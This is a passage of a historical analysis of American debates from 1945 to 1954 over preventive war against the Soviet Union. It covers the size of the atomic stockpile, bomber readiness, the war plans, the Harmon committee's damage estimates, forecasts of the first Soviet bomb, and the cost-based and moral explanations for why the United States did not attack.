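Taken literally, the line is too strong, because a successful attack could have delayed the Soviet bomb. It is still persuasive because attacking made war certain, while waiting only risked one. Suppose a later war would be five times as bad as a war now. Fighting now would still be the worse choice if the chance of the later war were below 20 per cent, even if fighting now would remove the danger for good. The advocates often wrote as if a later war were certain, and much of their case depended on that assumption.

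### Why an attack was politically out of reach

In the summer of 1945 the United States still needed the Soviet Union, because American commanders wanted its help against Japan. American Heritage's *We Can't Do Business With Stalin* dates the end of the alliance's "compelling necessity" to when Hitler's defeat became certain, which is fair only for Europe. If the United States had joined an attack on the Soviet Union in July, it would have gained a huge new enemy while still at war with Japan.

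This obstacle disappeared in August, but goodwill towards the Soviet Union remained. In a 1993 lecture (printed in Nitze and Drew), Nitze recalled that in 1945 only a minority of Americans expected the Soviet Union to be the main postwar problem, since it had done so much to defeat Hitler. Most wanted to work with Stalin, support the United Nations and leave the political disorder abroad largely to the British. In *The Lost Peace*, the historian Robert Dallek describes a worldwide longing for lasting peace at the end of the war.

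Truman shared some of this goodwill. In April 1948, he said he had gone to Potsdam grateful to the Russians, because their losses had meant fewer American ones (Truman Library, 1948). He had wanted to help Russia recover, and was surprised when it began breaking agreements less than three months later. He may have exaggerated his trust, since in April 1945 he had already accused Molotov of breaking agreements. But the government was slow to settle on a policy of opposition. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2004), Kennan's telegram influenced senior officials, yet American policy drifted between confrontation and cooperation for the rest of 1946.

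The Americans therefore trusted the Soviet Union most when attacking it would have been least dangerous to them. By the time the takeover of Czechoslovakia and the Berlin blockade had destroyed that trust, the first Soviet bomb was little more than a year away.

The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about one and a half million by 1950. In October 1948, during the blockade, Truman was still on record as wanting to cut the defence budget to between $5 billion and $7 billion. In early 1950 his defence secretary was committed to spending no more than $13.5 billion. The government would not pay for a larger army in peacetime, so it was in no position to start a war that might require a larger army to occupy or liberate half of Europe.

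The United States also depended on its allies. Its bombers needed airfields in Britain, and Western Europe would have suffered first if the Red Army had retaliated on the ground. Nitze's team wrote that for these allies total war meant, "initially, Soviet occupation". They feared that Western Europeans might drift towards neutrality even if the United States only took a firm line without enough troops to back it. The North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949 committed its members to help one another if attacked, but did not oblige them to help the United States in a war it had started.

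### The gamble on Soviet aims

But Kennan could have been wrong. He inferred Stalin's character from Soviet conduct and doctrine, and nobody in Washington could check what Stalin planned to do once he had enough bombs. If Stalin turned out to be another Hitler, American officials would find out too late. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, Russell and Churchill reasoned from this comparison that if the democracies should have fought Hitler early, they should also fight Stalin while they alone had the bomb.

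Kennan was still defending his judgement in September 1952, when he was ambassador in Moscow. In the National Security Archive's *Foreign Service Dispatch 116* (1952), he argued that Bolshevik leaders had never learned to see an outright attack on the capitalist world as the right approach, though they still hoped to expand their power.

The Korean War tested this view. Stalin approved the North Korean invasion, so he was willing to support a war. But Acheson had publicly placed South Korea outside the American defensive perimeter in January 1950, and Stalin sent an ally's army instead of his own. This fits Kennan's picture of a ruler who pushed where he expected little resistance. It also shows that even a cautious ruler could misjudge the resistance and help start a large war.

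Containment was meant to make the West less dependent on being right about Stalin. *Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR* (Love, 1950), an internal State Department memorandum, reports Acheson's view that agreements with Moscow were useless unless they recorded an existing situation. Nitze's team similarly insisted that agreements be enforceable, or at least that the West be able to detect violations and respond. This was a practical answer to the commitment problem, because the West would not need to believe a Soviet promise if it stayed strong enough to make breaking the promise unattractive.

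The economic figures in the National Security Council paper suggest that the West could afford this. The United States produced about $255 billion of goods and services in 1949 and spent 6 per cent of it on its military. The Soviet Union had about $65 billion available, including reparations, and spent 14 per cent. The team warned that the Soviet Union got more fighting strength for each dollar. But the Soviet Union could raise its effort by only about a quarter in an emergency, while the United States could increase its own several times over. The United States had partly chosen its military decline and could reverse much of it without a war.

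It could not reverse all of it, and the team accepted that there was no absolute defence. They feared a disastrous situation by 1954 if nothing changed, and hoped to delay it until the Soviet system changed. Containment therefore still relied on the Soviet leaders wanting to survive and recognising superior strength when they saw it. This was a much safer bet than relying on their goodwill, and Stalin's behaviour over Iran and Berlin supported it.

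Rearming could also frighten Moscow into the conflict it was supposed to prevent. Some versions of this worry came up in Nitze's meetings with outsiders, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant. Nitze was not persuaded, because he thought American weakness had encouraged both Pearl Harbor and Soviet risk-taking. Truman adopted the programme only after the Korean War began. He eventually approved a defence budget of $48.2 billion for the 1951 fiscal year, more than three times the limit his defence secretary had been trying to keep.

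### What waiting cost

Waiting was hardest on people under Soviet rule. In his 1947 article, Kennan considered what might happen if the West contained Soviet power for ten to fifteen years, but communist governments lasted in Eastern Europe until 1989. Soviet troops crushed uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and the West did not intervene. Nobody had asked the Poles or the Hungarians whether they wanted to wait, but a war to free them would have been fought in their own towns. The British plan of 1945 would have brought that fighting to Poland.

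Waiting also gave both sides time to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a world war, much as Kennan had hoped, but his policy had needed luck as well as patience. A nuclear war in 1983 could have killed far more people than the few atomic bombs that existed in 1946 could have.

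## Whether the atomic advantage could have won a war, and how long it would last

Attacking the Soviet Union would have taken luck too. The amount of luck needed depended on what American bombs could do to so large a country and how long the United States had before the Soviet Union built its own. Americans argued about both questions from 1945 to 1950, most of them without knowing how many bombs the United States had.

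### How many bombs there were

In January 1949 the United States had about fifty atomic bombs. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a speech that month whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", and said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes the speech.

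The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official nuclear stockpile totals for 1949 to 1961. The government had already released those for 1945 to 1948. Some reference works, such as Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, still print higher numbers. The official totals are the better guide, although the department warned that it might revise them.

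| End of year | Bombs, official total | Combined yield, in megatons | Bombs, higher series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

Even the official totals overstate the early arsenal, because a bomb in the stockpile was usually a set of parts. In April 1947 the United States probably had the parts for seven bombs and had not fully assembled any of them. It built only four bombs that year, then 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. The first mass-produced type went into production in March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, which helps explain that year's increase.

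### Getting a bomb to its target

Until 1948 the B-29 was the only aircraft that could drop an atomic bomb, and few of them had the necessary equipment. Avey (2019), in *Tempting Fate*, puts the number at 30 to 35 from 1946 to mid-1948, all in one group at Roswell, New Mexico. Battle (2026), in the student essay *Atomic Cowboys*, gives 22 for 1947. These aircraft could not reach the Soviet Union from America, so they needed bases abroad. In 1948 a crew of 39 took almost two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could prepare only two a day, so the whole stockpile of 50 would have taken 25 days.

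The bombers might then have missed. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the American long-range bomber force, in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack. Avey reports that no crew hit the target. In 303 runs, half the simulated bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from the target, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy it.

LeMay's force improved quickly. On 26 April 1950 officers of Strategic Air Command (1950) told Air Force leaders that half of their 512 bombers could now carry atomic bombs. The average miss on a crew's first radar run at a target had fallen from about 5,000 feet in early 1949 to about 2,500. The officers estimated that a bomb would destroy most things within 5,000 feet, so they expected to hit their targets even if crews did worse in combat. But the crews had been practising over American cities such as Denver and Phoenix, without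 enemy fire.

The same officers listed what could still go wrong:

- They had enough information to attack 60 of the 123 areas on their target list. Reconnaissance aircraft would have to photograph the others first, and the command had about a quarter of the reconnaissance force this required.
- No fighter could escort the bombers over long distances, although for much of the year they would cross part of the route in daylight.
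- They planned to use eight British bases, but three had runways too short for a B-29.
- In Alaska, a B-36 that landed when the temperature was below minus 30 would probably not start again.

Bombers would begin moving to Britain on the second day of the emergency, and the first atomic strike would come on the seventh, with 70 bombs for 32 targets. If the British bases survived, the crews would attack all 123 areas in 30 to 40 days. A government planning a surprise attack could have moved its aircraft earlier, but it would have needed Britain's permission to bring in seven groups of bombers, and Soviet agents in Britain might have noticed them.

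### The war plans from Pincher to Offtackle

The American war plans assumed that Moscow would start the war, but they are still useful for judging whether an American attack could have succeeded, because it would have used the same bombers and faced the same Red Army.

The Pincher plans of 1946 envisaged a war much like the last one. As Gentile describes them, the Air Force would bomb Soviet industry from Britain, Egypt and India while the country mobilised an army to invade, though the planners hoped the bombing might make an invasion unnecessary. The airmen's part of the plan concentrated on oil, and Battle says they found two-thirds of Soviet production in just 17 cities. But one of their generals admitted there would not be enough aircraft for all the bases on the charts.

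Broiler, which the Joint Chiefs approved in November 1947, called for dropping 34 atomic bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of that year. According to Battle, the planners had assumed they would have at least 100, because the Atomic Energy Commission kept the real number from them. Air Force leaders privately accepted that some B-29 crews would not have enough fuel to come home.

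As the plans called for heavier bombing, they aimed to defend less of Europe. In the Joint Chiefs' official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949*, Condit (1996) explains that tight budgets forced the chiefs to adopt a strategy that gave up Western Europe and eastern Asia at the start of a general war. Their first joint emergency plan was Halfmoon, in 1948. Trojan, which followed, called for an opening atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities.

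The chiefs approved Offtackle in December 1949. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, sets out the course of the war it envisaged:

1. The Soviet Union attacks in Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and bombs Britain.
2. American atomic bombing fails to stop these offensives.
3. The Western allies lose the continent but hold Britain and North Africa.
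4. They keep bombing while they build up their forces, then fight their way back into Europe.

The chiefs therefore expected to fight much of the Second World War again, even with an arsenal of 170 atomic bombs.

### The Harmon committee on seventy cities

In October 1948 Forrestal, the defense secretary, asked the chiefs what the planned bombing would do to the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The officers reported on 12 May 1949.

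Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assumed that every bomb in Trojan's opening attack would reach its target. Under their orders, a separate study would assess the bombers' chances of getting through. Surprise would have helped more bombers get through, but the committee had already assumed that all of them would, so its report is a fair guide to an American surprise attack.

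The committee estimated the damage in two ways. It studied seven industries plant by plant, as far as the intelligence allowed. It also estimated what share of Soviet urban area the bombs would wreck, assuming that most industry stood where most people lived. The second method suggested that the bombs would put 20 to 30 per cent of Soviet industry out of use until it was rebuilt. The committee then allowed for dead workers, broken supply links and general confusion, and concluded that industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 per cent. It admitted that some of its figures looked more precise than they were.

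The attack would probably destroy about three-quarters of oil refining and almost all production of high-grade aviation fuel. Steel capacity would fall from about 18 million tons a year to under 11 million, but electricity generation would barely fall. The attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and injure about 4 million more.

The committee also worked out what would happen if fewer bombs arrived. It rounded the figures, so the number of deaths in the last row is slightly higher than its main estimate.

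| Share of the planned bombs delivered | City area with at least medium damage | City area with any damage | Deaths | Other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 9% | 750,000 | 1 million |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 1.5 million | 2 million |
| 75% | 15% | 27% | 2.25 million | 3 million |
| 100% | 20% | 35% | 3 million | 4 million |

This would have been a catastrophe, but the Soviet Union had survived worse, losing about 27 million people between 1941 and 1945 and still winning the war. The committee wrote that the bombing "would not, per se, bring about capitulation" or seriously weaken the government's hold on the people. For most Soviet people, it would confirm what propaganda had told them about foreign powers, and would "unify these people and increase their will to fight". A minority might hope the bombs would free them, but they would be too few to affect the war unless Allied forces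 arrived quickly to help.

The Joint Chiefs drafted a covering memorandum that generally accepted these conclusions. They described the ones about morale as informed opinion, which was fair because there was no precedent for an atomic attack on seventy cities. The physical estimates were better supported, though the committee had little reliable information about Soviet stockpiles.

The planners had reserved some bombs for Soviet atomic plants, but knew too little about the plants to assign any bombs to them. The committee also did not expect the bombs meant for the 70 cities to hit much of the Soviet atomic programme. This was particularly damaging to the case for preventive war, because its advocates mainly wanted to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. An attack in the summer of 1949 could therefore have killed millions of people without achieving that aim.

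Harmon's committee still thought that only atomic bombing could quickly do serious damage to the Soviet Union's ability to wage war, that it would save many Allied lives in a long war, and that the United States should be ready to deliver as many bombs as possible. They thought the bomb would greatly help an army fighting its way to victory, but the United States did not have such an army in 1949.

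### Western Europe as a hostage

Harmon's committee expected that the Red Army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe "would not be seriously impaired". The army's tanks and ammunition were already with the troops or in depots, so destroying the factories would only affect it later. The Soviet Union could not yet attack American cities effectively, but even before it had an atomic bomb, it could retaliate against an American attack by taking Paris and Brussels.

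American officials feared a rapid Soviet advance. A National Security Council paper of November 1948, which Avey quotes, estimated that the Soviets could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. Other estimates were as short as two months. In March 1949 the British thought the West could muster about ten divisions against an attack. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe and another 135 to 140 at home.

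Some accounts make the Red Army look stronger than it was. Schnabel (1996), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1945-1947*, writes that the Soviet Union kept its forces almost at wartime strength. But the 175 divisions of the late 1940s were what remained of about 500 in wartime, and American intelligence rated a Soviet rifle division at half the combat power of an American infantry division. By that measure, the Soviet divisions already in Eastern Europe were still worth at least 15 American ones, while the West had ten divisions of all kinds. Avey reasonably concludes that American exaggeration of Soviet strength did not change the basic picture.

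How long the Red Army could have kept going is much less certain. The committee expected it to run short of fuel as the refineries burned, and to lose most of its air support and then much of its mobility. The timing depended on how much fuel the Soviets had stored, which the Americans did not know. Captured factories would not have helped quickly, since the committee thought it would take more than a year to get substantial amounts of steel from conquered countries. The Soviet Union might have conquered Western Europe and then been unable to hold it, but the Allies would have had to fight through the same cities again to drive the Red Army out.

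### The airmen's claims and Avey's limited monopoly

Airmen expected much more from the bomb. By 1947 Air Force planners were suggesting they could "kill a nation" by hitting the right points, including the centres of government. Battle says they thought this could win a war in days. Orvil Anderson's promise to break up the Soviet atomic sites in a week reflected the same thinking.

The Navy's leaders disagreed. In October 1948 Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, told his colleagues that the Navy had "honest and sincere misgivings" about sending unescorted bombers deep into the Soviet Union to find poorly located targets. Denfeld was competing with the Air Force for money and wanted to buy aircraft carriers. But eighteen months later, Strategic Air Command's own officers also reported that they lacked escorts and target information. They wanted more money too, but they had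 no reason to make their own force look useless. The Harmon report is even harder for the airmen to dismiss because an Air Force general led the committee.

Avey's book examines why countries without nuclear weapons so often stand up to countries that have them. He calls the American arsenal modest and the overall balance in conventional strength roughly even. The Soviets had far more soldiers in Europe, but the American economy was two to three times the size of theirs in 1949, and American factories were out of their reach. He says American planners expected the bombing to be slow and insufficient on its own. Any American victory would have come from mobilising industry and raising a huge army while the bombers wore the Soviet Union down.

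Avey also argues that Soviet strength gave Washington a reason to use the bomb, because the United States could beat a weak opponent without atomic weapons but could not have stopped the Red Army without them. In his view, Stalin therefore had to be careful. In August 1946 Stalin asked Turkey to change the rules for the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean and moved some troops nearby, but he dropped the request when Turkey refused with Western support. This fits Avey's explanation, though Stalin may have thought the straits were not worth a war.

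Soviet planners seem to have agreed with the Americans about how a war would go. Judging by evidence that Holloway calls fragmentary, they expected in 1950 that American atomic bombing would not defeat them and that their own army would push the West out of Europe and the Middle East. The quick victory the airmen envisioned would have required the Soviet government to collapse or surrender under bombardment, which the committee that had studied the question most closely did not expect.

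### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after Hiroshima. American forecasts had varied widely.

| When | Who | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science | Three or four years for any country with good scientific and technical resources |
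| May 1945 | General Groves | About twenty years |
| October 1946 | Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| January 1947 | General Wedemeyer | "Within a few years" |
| July 1948 and July 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

Of those who gave a definite date, Bush and Conant came closest. Other scientists, including the Chicago group that urged the government in June 1945 not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, also thought secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years. They knew that the physics was no secret and that the hardest thing to discover was whether a bomb would work at all. Hiroshima showed everyone that it would. Groves had a low opinion of Soviet industry and believed the United States and Britain had secured most of the world's good uranium ore.

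The intelligence agencies' estimates were more accurate than Groves's, but they still expected the monopoly to last several more years. A CIA paper dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet government had been too optimistic. Holloway notes that the test came twenty months later than the date the government had set in 1946.

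Groves's forecast would have let the United States wait until the 1960s to decide whether to attack, while Bush and Conant's would have required it to act by about 1948, when it had at most 50 bombs. The CIA's forecast left the advocates of attack a better chance than either, because the United States would have had both a large arsenal and no atomic rival for a year or two. It had 841 bombs at the end of 1952 and 1,169 a year later, so a monopoly lasting until mid-1953 would have ended with about a thousand.

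### Too few bombs, then too late

The American atomic monopoly was almost over by the time the arsenal was large. In 1946 no other country was close to having a bomb, but the United States had only nine. When the monopoly ended in August 1949, it had somewhere between 50 and 170, and Harmon's committee had just concluded that an attack on this scale would not win a war. By the end of 1950 the United States had 299, but the Soviet Union had bombs too.

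The test changed the military balance only slightly at first. According to Holloway, the Soviets did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December. At the end of that year the United States had 170 bombs and the Soviet Union had material for about two. Some advocates could therefore argue in 1950 that the best moment had only just arrived. But even a few bombs could have destroyed London, which Soviet bombers could easily reach, and every month made it less likely that American crews would find all the bombs.

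Washington was partly responsible for this problem. In 1948 the armed services said they needed $23.6 billion just to maintain their existing strength. Truman asked Congress for $14.24 billion, partly because, according to Battle, he feared that rearming would provoke the Soviets into war. A government planning to attack in 1949 would have spent more on bombers and trained their crews sooner. It would also have needed a large army in Europe to shield its allies. To be ready by 1949, it would have had to decide on war around 1946, when many Americans still hoped to work with Stalin. Moscow would also have seen the preparations.

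### A "wasting asset" after 1949

*A "Wasting Asset"*, an article by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, examines how American officials saw their atomic lead between 1949 and 1954. A wasting asset loses value whether or not its owner uses it. Trachtenberg found that worry about losing the lead extended through much of the government, far beyond the few people who openly called for war, and shaped policy on many questions.

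The worry did not always make officials bolder. Trachtenberg argues that in 1950 and 1951 they thought the United States was too weak to risk a general war, even though it had far more bombs than the Soviet Union, so they tried to avoid a showdown while they rearmed. As the new weapons arrived in 1952 and 1953, officials became more willing to take risks in Korea and elsewhere.

Holloway's account of the Korean War broadly fits this. Truman sent atomic bombs to Guam in April 1951, in case the Soviet Union joined the war, and brought them back in July. He never seriously considered using them in Korea. In February 1953 his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, told the National Security Council that it should consider using atomic weapons there, and in March he said the taboo against them would have to be destroyed. But Eisenhower also had a different view of the bomb from Truman, so the size of the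 arsenal can explain only part of the change. That September he wrote to his secretary of state that the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the most favourable moment, though he did not start one.

Trachtenberg's findings support TIME's answer to Anderson, that the best moment for a showdown might come after 1950. Between the end of 1950 and the end of 1953, the United States nearly quadrupled its number of bombs and increased its troops in Europe. Its chance of winning a war probably rose for several years after its atomic monopoly ended.

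### Rough values for 1946, 1949 and 1950

We can use the two-period model from the start of this history to see how these facts affected the case for attack. Suppose that winning means ending the war with Western Europe free and the Soviet Union without atomic bombs, and that "tomorrow" is about five years away. As before, p1 and p2 are the chances of winning now and tomorrow, and c is the cost of war. Nobody measured these chances, so the values below are illustrative, though they follow the direction of the evidence.

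| Date of attack | p1 | p2 | c | Value of war | Most that peace could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Summer 1949 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Late 1950 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In 1946 the United States was not yet a declining power in the model's sense. It had nine bombs and would have 438 by the end of 1951, so its chance of winning a war was more likely to rise than fall over the next five years. By 1949 it could expect to decline, because the Soviet Union would probably have a useful arsenal by 1954. In 1950 the expected decline was steeper, and war would have been more destructive because some Soviet bombs might have got through. A peaceful bargain was still possible in all three years, because the American chance of winning an immediate war was too low.

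Most of the dispute between Anderson and his critics was about p1. If he was right that American bombers could settle the matter in a week, p1 in 1950 was perhaps 0.9. War would then have been worth 1.3, more than any available peace, and attacking would be the better choice in the model. With the other values in the table unchanged, attacking would have been better only if p1 was above 0.7 in 1949 or 0.75 in 1950. Nothing in the Harmon report or the Offtackle plan suggests odds that good.

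The right-hand column is also only an upper limit. Stalin was not offering the West everything it wanted, and he kept Eastern Europe. But if the West already had 60 per cent of what was at stake and could keep it in both periods, waiting was worth 1.2, more than war in any row of the table. Whether the West could keep that share depended on what Stalin would do once he had more bombs.

The result changes in Fearon's longer model, in which the future never ends. With the same chances of winning and his δ at 0.9, peace is still the better choice in 1946, but attack is better in both 1949 and 1950. This assumes that victory lasts forever. Harmon's committee expected the Soviet Union to repair its industry, and the planned bombs would have missed most of its atomic plants. Unless an army occupied the country or inspectors could search it freely, the Soviet Union could have gone back to building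 a bomb, and the United States would have faced the same choice again a few years later.

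## Which reasons for rejection carried the weight

The odds of winning were poor, but governments can reject a war for other reasons. Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the Americans held back because of the likely losses or because they thought it wrong to start a war. The distinction matters because the odds can improve, and a moral objection might still prevent an attack when victory looks likely.

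### Cost, principle and doctrine

Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts happen because a state decides to arm, not because its economy grows faster. If a rival can see that decision and would attack to prevent the state from arming, arming is pointless, and both sides stay at peace. Hidden programmes are more dangerous because a state may try to finish its weapons before anyone notices, and a rival that suspects this may strike without conclusive evidence.

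The Soviet bomb was a shift of this kind. Nearly all American experts expected it, though they did not know when it would come or where all the plants were. On this theory, the United States had a motive to strike on incomplete evidence, and Stalin had a reason to fear that it would. He built the bomb anyway, and the United States did not attack. The theory can explain both facts if a war would have been worse for the United States than a Soviet bomb, because the threat of attack would then not have been credible.

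That explanation is not circular, because the evidence of a high cost goes beyond the fact that no war happened. The Harmon committee and Offtackle had both concluded that atomic bombing would not stop the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe. The explanation does seem to conflict with the two-period model, in which the cost of war cancels out because the rising side later uses its rival's dread of war to extract as many concessions as possible. If the rising side never demands that much, the high cost of war becomes a good reason to wait.

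The political scientist Scott Silverstone has studied the moral explanation most closely. His *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003) tests an old claim that democracies cannot start preventive wars. Hans Morgenthau wrote in 1948 that preventive war was "abhorrent to democratic public opinion", and Randall Schweller argued in 1992 that only undemocratic great powers had ever started one. Schweller's reasons were that voters do not want to pay for a war that nobody has forced on them, and that they think it immoral to kill people because of a forecast. As Silverstone notes, the first reason applies to any expensive war, so only the second is a moral objection to preventive war in particular.

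Silverstone found this moral objection throughout the American debate, but also moral arguments for attack. James Burnham, who in 1950 hoped to defeat communism without atomic bombs, had argued that striking was "morally obligatory" if war was coming anyway and a sudden blow would save lives. Silverstone concludes that the United States was too weak before late 1949 for anyone to know whether its morals would have held it back. He considers Truman's response in 1950 the best evidence that they did hold it back. In a later book, *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), he gives principle more weight, describing a norm against preventive war that politicians and citizens shared for several decades after 1945.

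According to Silverstone, George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) is the only major study that firmly credits democratic norms with the decision not to attack. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, written for the Pentagon in 2008, makes the same argument. It treats the shortage of bombs and the weakness of Western armies as partial explanations, and gives most weight to the Americans' belief that they were not the kind of people who started wars.

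Gentile mainly asks why the idea arose, and he thinks it followed from what airmen already believed about bombing. He quotes Orvil Anderson saying, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit," in an interview that his notes date to September 1943, almost two years before the first atomic test. Gentile also disagrees with the historian Russell Weigley, who thought American strategy turned to deterrence after August 1945. He argues that the planners of the late 1940s still meant to win a war, and that an early blow suited that purpose.

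Gentile's argument is convincing about the airmen, but it does not explain Ofstie, an admiral who wanted war but was not defending the Air Force's faith in bombers. It also does not explain why the government refused. Gentile attributes the refusal to officials' failure to settle what would justify an attack, and to the American ideal of never striking first. This explanation is closer to Quester's than his account of the planners might suggest.

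### How seriously officials took the idea

The advocates included members of the cabinet, though later writers have often treated them as cranks. History News Network's *The Immorality of Preventive War* recalls that people dismissed them during the Cold War as "a crowd of loonies".

*War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel 1990) is the fullest study of how far the idea got. Citing it, Silverstone reports that during the Berlin crisis of 1948 Forrestal and General Vandenberg recommended that Truman consider carrying out the Broiler war plan. Louis Johnson, who followed Forrestal as defense secretary, privately argued for preventive war in 1950. Within months of the Japanese surrender, a committee of intelligence officers working for the Joint Chiefs proposed an atomic strike if Soviet science and industry seemed to be approaching the capacity for an eventual attack on the United States, or even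 for "defense against our attack".

Some of these episodes are stronger evidence than others. The intelligence officers were advising their superiors, who did not adopt the proposal. Broiler was a plan for a war started by Moscow, and a defense secretary might well bring it up during a blockade that could have led to such a war. Johnson's case is the clearest, since he ran the Defense Department and wanted the United States to start the war. Trachtenberg too thinks the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars have believed, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work.

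Senior people discussed the idea, sometimes seriously. Silverstone counts Trachtenberg, as well as Buhite and Hamel, among the historians who think practical and moral reasons together explain why it went no further.

### Whether support rose with the arsenal

The timing of the calls for war is weak evidence that feasibility decided the matter. If it did, support for an attack should have grown as the United States became better able to carry one out. The stockpile grew every year, and the loudest public calls for war did come in 1950. But the Soviet atomic test and the outbreak of the Korean War, which came within twelve months of each other, could also explain those calls, and most of the people making them had no idea how many bombs there were. Groves, who knew the number, talked about destroying other countries' atomic programmes in early 1946, when the United States had fewer than ten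 bombs.

In April 1947 David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman that not one bomb was ready for immediate use. Whatever Truman thought about the morality of a surprise attack, he could not have ordered an effective one that spring.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* raises the good objection that the United States had few bombs because its government had not paid for more, so the shortage needs explaining too. If Truman had wanted to keep the monopoly by force, he could have kept the wartime bomb programme running at full speed. The same goes for the weak Western armies. On this argument, the West lacked the means to attack because it did not want to attack, so the lack of means cannot explain why it did not want to.

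But a government can fail to prepare for a war without having any moral objection to it. Silverstone cites the historian McGeorge Bundy's judgement that an arms race did not frighten Truman because he firmly believed the United States could stay decisively ahead for years. In the two-period model, this means Truman thought p2 would be almost as high as p1, so he had no reason to rush. This explains his inaction before 1949 better than either cost or principle does, because it could be true even if he never considered an attack.

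Opinion polls are another way to test these reasons. In July 1950, two weeks into the Korean War, Gallup asked Americans whether the United States should declare war on Russia now. Fifteen per cent said yes and 79 per cent said no. In August 1954 it asked whether to go to war while the country still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and 13 per cent agreed and 76 per cent disagreed. The American stockpile had grown several times over between the two polls, but they show no sign of a rise in support for war.

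The Soviet stockpile had also grown. NSC-68 put it at 10 to 20 bombs in mid-1950 and projected 200 by mid-1954. This weakens the test, because someone who considered only the risk of being bombed could have rejected an attack both times.

In October 1954, 64 per cent of Americans told Gallup that a major war with the Russians was bound to come sooner or later. If this sample is comparable to the other one from that year, at least 40 per cent of the public expected a war and still did not want to start it while the United States was ahead. By the advocates' reasoning, those people should have been in favour. Gallup did not ask for their reasons, but they may have thought it wrong, hoped they were mistaken about the future, or preferred a later war to one that month.

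*The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005) reports Silverstone's own survey of Americans. In November 2003, 76 per cent agreed that the United States should not attack countries that posed no imminent threat. But when asked about Iran and a suspected nuclear weapons programme, 47 per cent supported using force and 43 per cent opposed it. Support for the general principle weakened fairly easily once people had a particular enemy in mind. The Gallup questions of 1950 and 1954 also named the enemy, yet large majorities still said no. The likeliest reason for the difference is that a war with the Soviet Union would have been vastly more dangerous than one with Iran, which is some evidence that the danger of war carried weight in the rejection.

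### What Eisenhower's case adds

President Eisenhower is the most useful comparison with Truman because he had far more bombs and, in Silverstone's reading, none of Truman's instinctive distaste for attacking the Soviet Union. He raised the idea several times, including in his 1953 letter about a duty to future generations. When Churchill argued for acting before the Russians caught up, Eisenhower answered, by Churchill's account, that "it ought to be considered". In June 1954 he asked the National Security Council whether the country should prepare now to fight the Soviet Union, and added that he had raised the question more than once and never facetiously.

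By the end of that year Eisenhower had signed NSC 5440, a policy paper that rejected preventive war. Silverstone finds three reasons, none of them a belief that such a war was wrong in itself. The United States could no longer prevent a Soviet atomic reply that might kill millions of Americans. Eisenhower could not see what anyone would do with the world after winning such a war. And Congress could hardly meet in secret to debate and vote for a surprise attack. Kennan made a similar point about the constitution. Only a country with an independent legislature would face this practical obstacle, so democracy may restrain a government even when its leaders have no moral objection.

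John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, did object on principle. He wrote that no man should claim the power to decide that mankind would benefit from killing tens of millions of people. Eisenhower and Dulles reached the same decision for different reasons, so we can't tell from the signed policy which of them would have changed his mind if the odds had been better.

### Whether officials refused before weighing the odds

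If principle had been the deciding reason, officials would have refused without needing to know whether an attack would work. The papers from the four main decisions allow a rough check of this.

| Decision | Who decided | Reasons on paper | What nobody asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| British study, June 1945 | The Chiefs of Staff; Churchill accepted their advice | The size of the Red Army; no quick victory; the risk that the Americans would tire | Whether the public and the troops would support it; whether the United States would take part |
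| Crossroads paragraphs, 1947 | The Joint Chiefs, who referred them to Forrestal and Truman | The subject was political and outside the chiefs' purview | Whether a strike would succeed with the bombs then available |
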